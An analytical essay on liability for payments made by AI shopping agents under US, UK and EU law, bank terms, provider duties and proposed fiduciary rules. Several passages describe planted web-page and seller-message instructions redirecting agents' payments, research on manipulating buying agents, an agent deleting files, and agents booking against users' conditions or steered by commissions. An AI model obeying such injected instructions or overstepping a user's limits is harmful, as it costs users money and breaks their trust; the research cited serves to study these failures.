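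Goodwin is probably right about the ordinary case of an agent that breaks its user's conditions. The comment on family members and co-workers describes almost the same situation, and the argument about the word "person" doesn't help consumers. But Goodwin cites no court decision on an AI agent, and its conclusion is too strong when an attacker controls the agent. At a congressional hearing reported in the Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026), the institute's Paige Pidano Paridon said that Congress and regulators should consider what happens when an agent makes a payment it was not authorised to make. The institute represents banks, so her statement suggests that they are not certain of the answer.

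The burden of proof helps consumers somewhat. According to the Consumer Bankers Association, the bank has to prove that a debit or credit card payment was authorised. If a customer denies making a transfer, a correct password isn't enough proof, because the login record is the same whether the customer, an agent or a thief logged in. The bank needs evidence that the transfer came from the customer or from someone the customer gave access to.

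### Four versions of the $380 charge

Suppose the Lisbon user is charged $380 in four ways. In the first, the agent books the non-refundable room, as in the original case. In the second, it pays a fake hotel that a criminal has advertised online. In the third, thieves steal the user's card details from the agent provider and spend $380 at an online shop. In the fourth, the user withdraws the agent's access, but the agent books a room anyway. The table gives the likely results under federal rules alone.

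| Version | Debit card | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| Broken condition | User probably bears $380 | User probably bears $380, with a weak case for a dispute |
| Fake hotel | Uncertain | User probably gets $380 back because no room exists |
| Theft from the provider | User gets at least $330 back after a prompt report | User gets $380 back |
| Purchase after the user revoked access | Refund if the bank already had notice; otherwise the user probably bears $380 | Same |

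In the fake hotel case, a credit card user can rely on the rules about services that never arrive. Regulation E has no similar right for debit cards, so a debit card user would have to show that the payment was unauthorised. The CFPB's comment helps if a criminal obtained the access device from the consumer through fraud. The user would argue that the fake hotel did this when it collected the card details, while the bank would reply that the user's own agent chose to pay. If the criminal later used the same details for a second charge, the user would have a much stronger claim to that money.

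The third version is the clearest. The user gave the card to the provider, not to the thieves, so the exclusion for people with permission doesn't apply. If the user learns of the theft on Monday and reports it by midnight on Wednesday, the loss on a debit card is limited to $50. If the user waits until Friday and the thieves take the money on Thursday, the loss could be the full $380. If the card is a credit card, the user owes nothing, because the thieves used only the card number on a website.

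A harder case falls between the second and third versions. A criminal plants instructions on a web page, and the agent follows them and sends $380, but the criminal never sees the card details. Regulation Z's comment counts a payment as unauthorised if a criminal obtained the card or "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud. Regulation E's comment mentions only obtaining the access device. A credit card user would therefore have the better argument, although neither comment was written with such an attack in mind.

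In the fourth version, the result depends on whom the user told. Switching off the agent in its app may end its authority under agency law, but both regulations require notice to the bank or card issuer. A user who only switches it off in the app could still have to pay for the room. The safest course is to switch off the agent and also call the bank, naming the agent and its provider. Under Regulation E, a phone call is enough, and the notice counts even if the employee who handles such matters never receives it.

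### How the UK and the EU differ

Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 and the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form they had agreed with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. If a card or code was lost or stolen, the customer may have to bear up to £35 in the UK or €50 in the EU.

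The Lisbon user would probably fare no better in the UK. The user consented in advance to card payments for a hotel within a limit, and the bank received a payment that matched this description. The missing right to cancel is a term of the hotel booking, not of the payment. A customer who gives an agent a banking password could even be worse off than in the United States. If the customer's gross negligence leads to an unauthorised payment, the customer can lose the whole amount, whereas under Regulation E negligence does not affect the customer's liability.

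Both systems also license companies that start payments from a customer's bank account. If such a company causes an unauthorised payment, the bank refunds the customer first and then claims the money from the company. This arrangement would suit AI agents because the customer deals only with the bank. But it doesn't make a payment unauthorised just because the agent broke a condition the customer set, and an agent that logs in with the customer's password may have no licence.

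When British credit card users buy something costing more than £100 and no more than £30,000, section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 also makes the card company share the seller's liability for misrepresentation or breach of contract. The House of Lords decided in 2007 that this covers purchases abroad, so a user could still claim for a hotel in Portugal. Section 75 would help with the fake hotel, as long as the card payment went to the seller and not to an intermediary that broke the legal link the section requires. It would not help with the broken condition, because the real hotel told the truth and kept its contract.

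The UK also protects some people who make a payment themselves because a criminal deceived them. Freshfields (2026), a law firm, explains that the sending bank must reimburse victims of such "authorised push payment" fraud in most cases, up to £85,000, and that the sending and receiving banks share the cost equally. The scheme covers only bank transfers induced by fraud, so it excludes the Lisbon card payment and any honest mistake by an agent.

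Freshfields warns that banks could face large losses if lawmakers took a similar approach to AI agents, because agents can authorise many payments quickly. It suggests that banks use contracts to share the risk with agent developers. That would be fairer than leaving all the losses with banks, which can't improve how an agent reads cancellation terms. According to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, the Treasury is due to respond in the last quarter of 2026 to a consultation that covers agents' payments, and the Financial Conduct Authority is due to issue policy statements in 2027 and 2028.

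The European Parliament and EU member states provisionally agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation in November 2025. It would require banks to refund customers deceived by fraudsters posing as their bank. The new rules apply only after formal adoption and a transition period, so PSD2 still governs payments in late 2026. Even then, the refund would not help the Lisbon user, because nobody pretended to be the bank.

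### What the banks did in autumn 2026

In October and November 2026, several large US financial firms announced restrictions on agents that log in with a customer's password. Some try to block these agents, some make customers responsible for what the agents do, and some do both. Press and legal accounts often confuse the two measures. A legal update in the National Law Review states that four institutions will not permit such logins, but its table shows that one of them, Wells Fargo, allows them at the customer's risk. The table below lists the two measures separately.

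| Institution | Does it keep agents out? | Does it make customers responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Yes, according to its chief executive and a spokeswoman | Yes, in terms that take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Charles Schwab | Yes, it blocks unauthorised agents that try to move clients' money | No such change reported |
| Citi | Yes, it doesn't permit agents to log in or make transactions | Yes, in its updated Online User Agreement |
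| Wells Fargo | Not generally, but it can restrict or block them | Yes, in terms that took effect on 24 November |
| PNC | No block reported | Yes, according to TechRadar |

Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, named Meta's Muse among the agents the bank would not allow into customers' accounts, and spoke of "rogue agents". But under the bank's new Digital Services Agreement, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything the agent does. This is compatible with blocking agents, because a bank can't reliably recognise an agent that uses a customer's password and so needs a rule for the payments that get past its block.

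Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, told Bloomberg that 10 to 20 times a week the firm stops unauthorised agents from moving clients' money. That is a small number for a large brokerage, but it can include only the agents that Schwab detects.

Wells Fargo writes in its summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, that requests through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". According to the National Law Review, the bank goes further in Section 15 of the full agreement, where it treats all of an agent's transactions as authorised by the customer and accepts no duty to monitor what agents do.

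Citi told reporters that customers who give outside agents access to their accounts are responsible for what those agents do. TechRadar reported that Citizens and PNC made similar changes, and that JPMorgan and Bank of America had acted before Citi. It noted that Citi's rule doesn't add liability for customers who use the bank's own AI tools. A customer who makes the same request to Citi's assistant and to Muse could therefore be liable for an error only if Muse makes it. Citi can defend the difference because it controls and tests its own tools, though the rule also gives customers a reason to prefer Citi's tools.

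These policies mainly concern bank logins, so they don't automatically stop an agent from using a card the customer has stored with the agent's provider, as in the Lisbon case. Goodwin notes that banks could restrict card use by agents too.

### What a bank's terms cannot take away

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act forbids banks from using their terms to make customers waive their rights under the act, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's analysis of CFPB guidance. A bank also can't rely on a contract's definition of an unauthorised payment if it gives the customer less protection than the law. Under the CFPB's official comment, no agreement may increase the customer's liability for an unauthorised transfer beyond the limits in Regulation E.

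The new terms affect the four versions of the Lisbon charge differently. They change little when the agent breaks a condition, because Regulation E probably puts the loss on the customer anyway. When thieves steal a debit card number from the provider, the terms can't make the customer pay more than the regulation allows. TechRadar reported that customers would be "fully at fault" even if someone hacked the agent. That may be the banks' position, but a bank that refused every refund after a hack would have a weak legal case.

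The customer also keeps the right to end an agent's access. Once the bank has notice, it can't charge the customer for the agent's later payments by relying on a term that treats all of them as authorised. The National Law Review's update advises banks to make this right workable by training staff to record the agent's name and provider, and by replacing passwords on request. It also suggests putting the warning about agents where customers are likely to connect one, rather than only in a long agreement.

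The same update suggests that a bank with its own approved connection for agents could more easily argue that sharing a password was unreasonable. That argument wouldn't help the bank much with a theft under Regulation E, because negligence doesn't increase a customer's liability. But the bank could still cut off the customer's online access for breaking its rules, which many people would find worse than losing $50.

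New terms are most likely to matter in cases the regulation doesn't clearly answer, such as when planted text misleads an agent or a payment goes through a separate wallet. A court would first have to decide whether the payment was unauthorised under the regulation. If so, the terms would not affect the customer's right to a refund. Otherwise, they would support the bank, though it might have won without them. Their main effect may be to deter complaints from customers who read them and assume they have no rights.

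### Security or deposits?

Banks have good security reasons to keep agents away from passwords. An agent that logs in as the customer can do anything the customer can, as the National Law Review notes. Banks also use a second check, such as a code sent to a phone, to confirm that a person is present, and this check fails if an agent receives the code. Criminals already impersonate agents in messages. Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy to let companies know when a personal agent is acting for a customer, which could solve part of the problem.

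Critics can point to a more self-interested motive for the banks' response. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, warned that agents could automatically move people's money out of checking accounts, which pay about 0.1%, into alternatives that pay between 3.3% and 5%. A $10,000 balance would then earn $330 to $500 a year instead of $10. Banks lend out these cheap deposits, and one estimate put the possible cost to them at $47 billion a year. The National Law Review's update lists this loss of deposits first among four concerns that drove the banks' response.

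The evidence supports both motives, security and keeping deposits. Wells Fargo lets agents move money at the customer's risk, which it would be unlikely to do if banks cared only about deposits. But the restrictions go further than password security requires. JPMorgan Chase and Citi let approved services read account data, so an agent can find out that its user would earn $400 more elsewhere but can't transfer the money. Schwab is developing controlled connections for agents that also exclude transfers. A connection with its own login, a spending limit and a list of permitted accounts would meet many of the security objections. If banks offer one for payments to shops but not for transfers to rival banks, the critics' claim that they are protecting deposits will look much stronger.

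Federal rules could decide part of this dispute. In 2024, the CFPB issued a rule under section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act that required banks to share account data for free with companies the customer had authorised. Banks sued, and a court blocked enforcement. The CFPB sent a revised proposal for White House review in August 2026. Open issues include whether banks may charge for access and who qualifies as the customer's representative. Even a rule that gave agents broad access would mainly give them data. According to the Consumer Bankers Association, section 1033 doesn't address who is liable for payments that agents make.

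### Protection beyond the legal minimum

Card networks already give customers more than federal law requires. According to the Consumer Bankers Association's paper, the major networks waive the $50 that a customer could otherwise owe for unauthorised payments. That doesn't help the Lisbon user if the payment counts as authorised. The networks also offer chargebacks, which let the customer's bank take a disputed payment back from the merchant. A chargeback might recover a debit card payment to a fake hotel when Regulation E doesn't cover it.

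The networks have also begun to set rules for agent providers. Goodwin reports that Visa requires a provider to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep records of each transaction. If those limits must include the cancellation condition, the Lisbon provider broke the rule. Visa could then penalise the provider, but the rule as Goodwin describes it doesn't give the user a refund.

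American Express goes further, and in November 2026 Kiplinger listed it as the only credit card provider that protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI. This kind of cover fills the largest gap in the legal rules because it can apply to authorised payments. Its value to the Lisbon user would depend on the conditions. A narrow policy might cover an agent that buys the wrong size of shoe but exclude one that overlooks a cancellation term. The card company would also need proof of the original instruction, such as a signed mandate or the provider's log. For people without such cover, Aaron Painter, who runs the identity company Nametag, suggests in Kiplinger giving the agent a separate account with little money in it, which limits the loss whatever the law turns out to be.

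Agents may also weaken these protections by choosing how to pay. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that they could prefer new payment systems, such as those based on cryptocurrency, because merchants pay lower fees there. Suppose a hotel offers 2% off a $380 room for paying this way. The user would save $7.60 but might lose the right to a chargeback if the hotel turned out to be fake. An agent told only to find the lowest price would probably take the discount. The loss of protection is real, though the warning also serves the interests of the association's members, who earn money from card payments.

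Six banks published principles for shopping by agents in September 2026: ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest. PYMNTS reported that they warned some providers could favour payment methods with weaker safeguards. The banks want customers and merchants to have choice and control over how they pay and get paid, and they criticise the "unclear and inefficient allocation of liability". TechRadar lists Bank of America among the banks that changed their terms to hold customers responsible, which makes the allocation clearer, but mostly by giving the loss to the customer.

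The principles are voluntary and don't entitle anyone to a refund. Their most useful observation is that dispute procedures leave out some of the companies involved. If the Lisbon user disputes the charge, the procedure involves the user's bank, the card network, the hotel and the hotel's bank, but not the agent provider, which received the instruction and ignored part of it.

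## What the company behind the agent owes the user

If neither the hotel nor the bank returns the $380, the Lisbon user can ask the agent provider for the money. The provider's agent booked a room that met only two of the three conditions the user gave it. Whether the provider has to pay depends on what duties it owed the user.

Someone who acts for another person usually owes that person a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care is to do the job competently. The duty of loyalty is to do it for that person's benefit, rather than for personal gain or to benefit someone else. An estate agent breaches the duty of care by forgetting to pass on a good offer, and breaches the duty of loyalty by arranging a cheap sale to a cousin, even if the sale is handled expertly.

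Human agents owe both duties, but agency law may not apply to a company that provides an AI agent. The user therefore has to look for these duties in the company's terms and in consumer law.

### Two ways to end up in the same room

In the original case, the model overlooked a line in the hotel's entry, which is a failure of care. Now suppose the booking site pays the provider a 10% commission on non-refundable rooms only, and the provider has instructed the agent to favour rooms that earn a commission. The agent finds a similar refundable room for $390 but books the non-refundable one for $380, which earns the provider $38. The user gets the same cheerful message saying that two nights in Lisbon were booked under budget.

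| What the user has to show | Failure of care | Failure of loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The provider had to deliver a competent service | The provider had to put the user's interests first |
| Breach | A competent provider would have checked the cancellation terms | The commission influenced the choice |
| Evidence | The instruction, the room's terms and the agent's log | The provider's contracts with merchants, its instructions to the model, and many bookings to compare |
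| Loss | $380, if the trip falls through | Possibly none, since agency law can make a human agent hand over a secret commission even if the client lost nothing |

Disloyalty is much harder to prove. The contracts and instructions are confidential, and a single booking is weak evidence because the provider can point out that the room it chose was $10 cheaper.

The provider can't defeat the care claim by arguing that every cancellable room in Lisbon cost more than $400 that week, so the user could never have had what they asked for. A competent agent would have gone back to the user without booking anything, and the user would still have the $380.

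### What providers promise and disclaim

Meta advertises Muse as a service that gets results. Its examples at the US launch were selling a car for more and lowering a bill. But its US terms hold users responsible for the agent's actions.

Meta does offer some protection for purchases. Muse was the first agent covered by the purchase protections of Link, Stripe's wallet. They cover lost or damaged items and price drops, and include free returns on eligible purchases. Free returns would help someone whose agent bought the wrong shoes, but would be of little use if it booked the wrong hotel room.

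Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) also states that every purchase needs the user's approval and that users review what Muse produces. But Meta executives acknowledged at the US launch that people who have to approve every small action may start approving by reflex, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). A company that foresees this can't fairly treat every approval as a considered decision.

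In 2025, OpenAI's US terms of use offered its services "as is" and did not guarantee that they would be accurate or error-free. The terms also limited what a customer could recover to the greater of $100 or the amount paid for the service in the previous 12 months. The table applies that limit to the $380 loss, assuming a full year's subscription at late 2026 prices.

| ChatGPT plan | Paid in 12 months | Most the user could recover |
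|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | $100 |
| Plus, at $20 a month | $240 | $240 |
| Pro, at $100 a month | $1,200 | The full $380 |

To recover even these amounts, the user must first show that OpenAI broke a duty. The formula made some sense for a chatbot, where a bad answer might cost someone the value of the subscription, but an agent with a stored card can lose the user as much as a year's fees in one purchase.

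Other companies' terms also put the risk on the account holder. Under Unity's *Terms of Service*, which cover software for making video games, rule-breaking by any AI agent that uses a customer's account counts as the customer's own. In the autumn, Meta planned new terms that would make businesses on its platforms entirely responsible for AI errors, according to National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms*. Meta paused the terms on 28 October, as the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) noted when it opened an investigation into them. The investigation is about the use of publishers' content, not agents' mistakes.

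A user could therefore be held responsible for an agent's mistake under the seller's terms and have no claim under the provider's. US courts can refuse to enforce a grossly one-sided contract under a doctrine called unconscionability. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reports suggestions that disclaimers putting all responsibility on users may be open to challenge under this doctrine. Goodwin adds that a provider can follow all of Visa's and Mastercard's rules for agents and still face customers' claims that it broke its contract or exceeded the authority they gave it. Neither source names a case in which a user has won.

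### "Reasonable skill and care" in the UK

British users of Muse have a better starting point. Meta told the CMA, which enforces consumer law, about Muse several weeks before launching it in the UK on 24 November 2026. The CMA (2026) announced that day that, after their discussions, Meta had changed its terms "to make them fairer for consumers".

The announcement doesn't include the new wording. According to Media Drum World's *Meta’s Muse AI shopper*, which relies on a report in WIRED, the CMA had Meta accept that it must use "reasonable skill and care" in providing Muse. Realtid's *Meta sa nej till test av AI-agent*, a Swedish article, describes the change similarly and also mentions a duty of professional diligence. Both report that the terms warn users that Muse may produce wrong outputs or fail to complete actions as intended.

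The promise and the warning are compatible. A surgeon who promises reasonable care doesn't guarantee recovery, so a patient who gets worse has to show that the surgeon's care fell below the profession's standard. Similarly, Meta doesn't guarantee that Muse will get every booking right, but the warning shouldn't protect Meta from a claim that it built or ran the agent carelessly.

In the UK, section 49 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015 already adds a duty of reasonable care and skill to contracts for services, and a trader can't exclude it. An express promise is still useful in Muse's case, because without one Meta might have argued that users of the free basic version have no contract for a service, or that Muse is digital content, which falls under different rules.

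The promise does not cover loyalty, but the CMA's statement partly does. It requires suppliers to put customers' safety, security and interests "at the heart of design". The CMA also expects the terms to match the advertising and says they "should not contain surprises for the consumer about where responsibility lies". A supplier that advertises an agent as able to handle purchases but disclaims all responsibility for them in its terms would have trouble meeting that expectation.

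### The guidance on businesses' own agents

Under the CMA's general guidance from March, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business answers for its AI agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even if another company designed the agent. The business should train and test the agent, have a person check its work, and act quickly when it goes wrong. A business that breaks consumer law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes that the guidance itself isn't binding.

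Most of the guidance's examples concern a shop's agent dealing with the shop's customers, for instance by processing refunds. Media Drum World concludes that the guidance doesn't directly settle what happens when a user's own assistant misreads an instruction. That is right about who pays for a particular mistake, but an agent provider is also a business with the user as its customer.

One example in the guidance is close to the Lisbon case. A company runs a deal comparison service whose agent asks customers what they want and recommends the cheapest matching offers. As a matter of care, the CMA expects the results to match the customer's criteria. If the agent keeps including deals that don't match, the company has to fix the problem quickly. As a matter of loyalty, the company is also expected to disclose how it ranks the results and what links it has with suppliers. A provider whose agent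 also books the deal can hardly owe its customers less.

The CMA acts mainly on patterns that affect many people, so a guest with one bad booking would probably have to use a small claims court. *CMA Announces Three More Consumer Protection Settlements* (2026), by the law firm Slaughter and May, reports that AI products are among the CMA's new enforcement priorities.

Some agents will also fall under financial regulation, which sets stricter standards. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has warned that companies can't escape its rules by calling themselves technology providers if their agents carry out regulated services, according to The News International's *Meta’s Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026). Whether the rules apply depends on what the agent does. The Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) gives the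 example of an assistant that at first explains a household's spending and, after an update, recommends loans. Its provider might then need a credit broker's licence.

The FCA had wanted to know more about Muse before the launch. Colin Payne, the FCA's head of innovation, said Meta turned down a joint test in the regulator's sandbox, Media Drum World reported. He also said such tests usually take weeks or months to plan and that Meta had told the FCA of its plans only the month before. Meta said it had engaged constructively with regulators.

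### Would the Lisbon provider fail the test?

If the Lisbon provider had promised reasonable skill and care, it would probably defend itself by showing that it had tested the agent on thousands of bookings, that the error rate was low, and that it had warned users about mistakes. The user could reply that the condition was explicit and that a cheap automatic check would have caught the mistake before the payment.

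The user's reply seems stronger. Goodwin discusses whether a provider may treat a purchase as authorised once it meets the most material conditions, such as whether the sale is refundable or final. If the user had stated this condition and the provider didn't check it, the provider would find it hard to call the omission reasonable. The provider would have a better defence in Goodwin's example of the one-hour flight connection, because the user had never mentioned it.

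A provider could also argue that no other company checks cancellation terms, so it met the industry standard. American courts have not always accepted that defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the tugs unseaworthy, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

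### Why EU product law may leave out the $380

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers defective software, including AI systems, but it does little for someone who has lost only money. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The manufacturer has to compensate people for harm caused by a defect even if it was not careless.

However, the user would have to prove a kind of harm that the directive covers. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the loss or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use for professional purposes. According to its preamble, "pure economic loss", a financial loss that doesn't result from such harm, does not by itself create liability. The Lisbon user lost $380 but suffered no injury, property damage or data loss, so the directive probably doesn't cover the loss.

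No-fault liability could cover an agent that deletes data. Summer Yue, who works at Meta, described how an agent called OpenClaw had deleted files from her Mac, according to Axios. If a commercial agent wiped a family's photo archive in the same way, the family could claim the cost of recovering it without showing that anyone had been careless. They could not make the same kind of claim if an agent spent $3,800 of their money on the wrong holiday.

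The directive leaves other claims open, so the user could still sue for breach of contract under national law. The EU's 2019 directive on digital content and services also requires a service to match its contract, including for many consumers who provide personal data instead of paying. Its main remedies are repairing the service, ending the contract or lowering the price, though a lower price doesn't help someone who uses the agent for free. Each member state sets its own rules on compensation.

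### The US Federal Trade Commission

The United States has no general law on what agent providers owe their users. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies on its power to act against unfair and deceptive business practices. In September 2024, its chair, Lina Khan, said "there is no AI exemption from the laws on the books" when the agency announced five cases over AI products and schemes.

One of those cases shows how this power can enforce a kind of duty of care. DoNotPay sold a service it called a robot lawyer, and the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service's output was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop claiming without evidence that its service was as good as a human lawyer. The commission finalised the order in February 2025, after Khan had left. A provider that claimed its agent was as reliable as a human travel agent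 would also need evidence.

But the commission has since become more cautious. In December 2025, it set aside its order against Rytr, another of the five companies, partly because it considered the order a burden on AI innovation. The approach also depends on what the company claimed, so a provider that promises little and warns users often may not have deceived anyone, even if its agent is careless.

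An FTC staff member wrote in 2023 that people should know when an AI product steers them to a seller because of a commercial relationship. Staff posts aren't binding, and this one covers only disclosure, not loyalty to the user. A provider could follow it and still favour merchants that pay it.

### Whose interests the agent serves

Meta has mixed incentives to be loyal to its users. It earns most of its revenue from advertising, and The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* notes how this contrasts with the promise that nothing users tell Muse will reach the advertising systems. The promise protects privacy, but it doesn't rule out an agent that favours certain shops, since a provider can do that without knowing anything about the user.

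In the UK, Meta has signed agreements with companies including Marks & Spencer, Currys, Sainsbury's and easyJet that let its Muse agent use their apps and navigate their websites more easily, according to The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners*. The article mentions no commission and no promise to recommend the partners, but easier access could still influence what Muse buys. If Muse can book with easyJet in seconds but has trouble using a rival airline's website, it may recommend easyJet more often, even if nobody at Meta intended it.

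A shopper could not notice this from one purchase. Payments for listing are a clearer problem. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that a provider may break competition and consumer law if it makes sellers pay to appear in the agent's results or favors its own goods.

### How agents choose when nobody has paid them

Two experiments from 2025 tested what sways agents that earn no commission. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and had several leading models buy products from it. They randomly varied the products' positions on the page, prices, ratings, number of reviews and labels, and kept everything else about each product the same, so they could measure how much each change affected the agent's choice.

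All the models favoured products in the top row, but they preferred different columns, so the same product could sell well to one model's users and badly to another's just because of its place on the page. The agents were less likely to buy products labelled as sponsored, which looks like loyalty to the user. They were also more likely to buy products the shop endorsed, which is less reassuring because the shop decides which products to endorse and may choose those that earn it the most.

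The researchers also let a seller's AI rewrite product descriptions to appeal to the buying agents. Small changes to a description could greatly increase a product's share of sales, although the product itself was no better.

A later revision of the paper tested newer models, and these agents did better on simple tasks where one product was clearly the best choice. They still preferred products in certain positions, even when they received the products as text without a visual page. This preference also varied between versions of a model, so an update could shift sales sharply from one product to another. A provider that tests its agent only at launch can't assume that the results still hold a few months later.

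*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft experiment, simulated a market in which customers' agents looked for restaurants or home repairs, wrote to businesses' agents that could respond, compared their offers and paid. One set-up had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The best models came close to the optimal result for customers when the search tool presented the right businesses, but did much worse when they had to find good matches among many options.

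All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received. Responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that offering better quality did. Some models were also easy to manipulate. Hidden instructions in a dishonest seller's messages led GPT-4o to send that seller all its payments, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack the researchers tried.

Taking the first offer is a failure of care, since a competent buyer would wait for the others. It also benefits whichever seller answers fastest, so the agent's provider could make money by selling merchants faster connections. The agent would then favour the merchants that paid, even without instructions to do so.

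Providers have since replaced the models in Microsoft's study, so the effect may be smaller in Muse or OpenAI's dots. Both experiments also used invented markets and no real money. They show that an agent can choose badly even when no one has deliberately biased it, so a suspicious choice is weak evidence that the provider favoured a merchant. Proving favouritism would require running the same requests with and without the commercial arrangement.

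### The case for treating providers as fiduciaries

A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, must by law put another person's interests ahead of their own. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that online companies that collect personal data should have such duties. The Future of Privacy Forum notes a growing debate about whether fiduciary duties apply to agents that buy things.

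The argument starts from the power that users give an agent. A social network holds their data, but an agent can also spend their money and commit them to contracts. This premise is stronger for an agent that acts alone, as in the Lisbon case, than for one that waits for the user to approve each purchase.

The next premise is that the user cannot check the agent's work. The CMA's statement supports this, because the CMA expects suppliers always to know far more than customers about how an agent works and what can go wrong. The Lisbon user could in theory compare the agent's choice with every other hotel in the city, but then the user would have little reason to use an agent.

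The third premise is that providers have interests of their own, which vary with their business model. A company that earns its money from subscriptions mostly wants satisfied customers, while one that earns commissions or sells advertising has a reason to steer them. The premise doesn't require proof that any provider has steered its customers, because fiduciary duties exist partly to remove the temptation.

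Supporters conclude from these premises that the law should treat agent providers like other people in the same position. This argument is incomplete because power and superior knowledge don't always create a fiduciary duty. A car mechanic knows more than the customer and could easily recommend a needless repair, but normally owes only competent and honest work. The best reason to treat an agent provider differently is that its software makes decisions on the user's behalf that bind the user to other people, which is closer to a broker's work.

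Under American law, robo-advisers, which invest customers' savings by algorithm, already owe their clients the same fiduciary duty as human investment advisers. In 2022, three Charles Schwab companies agreed to pay $187 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charges over their robo-adviser, without admitting or denying the findings. Schwab had advertised the service as free of advisory fees. According to the SEC, it kept part of clients' money in cash although its own analysis showed that they would earn less in most market conditions. A Schwab bank lent out the cash and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

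Nothing had malfunctioned, and a client who looked at the account would have seen an ordinary mix of investments. Holding the cash might not have breached a duty of care, because a cautious adviser can have good reasons to do so. The problem was Schwab's reason for holding it. The case also shows that a court or regulator can apply a duty of loyalty to software by examining the decisions of the company that designed it.

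### Cost, advertising and people who want a tool

The expense of fiduciary duties is a good argument against applying the full rules for trustees to small purchases, but a weaker one against a basic ban on secret commissions. A lawyer who charges hundreds of dollars an hour can afford to document every conflict of interest, but nobody would pay for that on a $15 phone cable. With a ban, a provider decides once whether to take payments from merchants, so the cost of compliance doesn't grow with each purchase. The larger cost would be the lost commissions, which the rule is meant to eliminate.

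Free services raise a more difficult problem. Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and the law professor David Pozen criticised Balkin's proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that directors of a company like Facebook already owe duties to its shareholders, who profit when the company exploits its users' attention and data. A duty to users, they argued, would either conflict with those duties or be too weak to change much. They also feared it would make the companies look more trustworthy than they were and distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as limits on the companies' market power.

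Their objection doesn't rule out fiduciary duties for every company with shareholders, since banks and brokers have both. Directors can serve shareholders by obeying the law, including laws that protect clients. The objection is stronger when a company makes its money from disloyalty to users. If commissions pay for a free agent, a strict duty of loyalty could end the free version, and people who can't afford $20 a month would lose access.

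Disclosure offers a compromise. Agency law lets a principal agree to a conflict of interest after learning the material facts, so a provider could state next to the price that it earns $38 from this hotel and that a cancellable room costs $10 more. With that information, the Lisbon user would probably have chosen the cancellable room. But disclosure works only if someone reads it, so it doesn't help when an agent buys without asking. For those purchases, a ban on paid steering would be more effective. Meta should lose little from such a ban if it keeps advertising out of Muse as promised.

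Some people may also want an agent that just follows instructions. A frequent traveller who knows which flight to book doesn't need a company that must consider their best interests, and may not want to pay for one. Such users might worry that the company would second-guess them and, for example, refuse to buy $3,000 concert tickets because their savings are low. The Future of Privacy Forum raises the related question of how far agents should adapt their actions to a user's financial wellbeing.

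Loyalty doesn't require that sort of supervision. A loyal broker can warn a client about a risky share and then buy it as instructed. A provider could sell both a tool that carries out exact orders and an agent that makes choices for the user, and owe a duty of loyalty only for the agent. But companies would like to advertise the agent and write terms for the tool. In the UK, the CMA demands that terms match the marketing, so it already has a reason to object, whether or not the provider counts as a fiduciary.

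## Ways to make failure costly for agents and their providers

A provider's duty of care does little for the Lisbon user if breaching it has no consequences. A consequence can compensate the user for the $380 and give someone a reason to prevent the next error, but it doesn't always do both. A government fine on the provider might prevent errors but leave the user uncompensated, while a public fund could repay the user without preventing further errors.

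### Can anyone punish software?

The argument that nobody can punish an agent rests on three claims. An agent owns nothing, so a court has nothing to take from it. Its operator can copy or rename it, so a ban or a bad record is easy to escape. A penalty may also not change how it behaves. If all three claims are true, a sanction has to reach a person or a company to have any effect.

The claim about property is correct under current law. In the Lisbon case, the card belongs to the user and the computers belong to the provider or its suppliers, so somebody else would pay any fine imposed on the agent. But lawmakers could allow agents to own property, as they already allow companies to.

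Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) stress in *Dissociative Identity* that agents are easy to copy, so an operator can replace a punished agent with an identical one in seconds. They cite a proof by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick that when new names are free, a market must either treat every newcomer badly or let cheats start again without penalty. This applies to open-source agents, which anyone can run under any name. It applies less well to Muse, because Meta runs it and Muse can't leave and come back as something else. Still, deleting one user's Muse would not punish Meta, which could supply another at once.

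Whether a penalty changes an agent's behavior is more disputed. Hu and colleagues point out that a model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same while people use it. They imagine a "virtual jail" in which an operator tells an agent that it has been punished. The agent may apologize and promise to do better, but the lesson disappears when the operator clears the text the agent was reading. Stored notes can preserve the lesson, but operators can delete them and attackers can add false ones.

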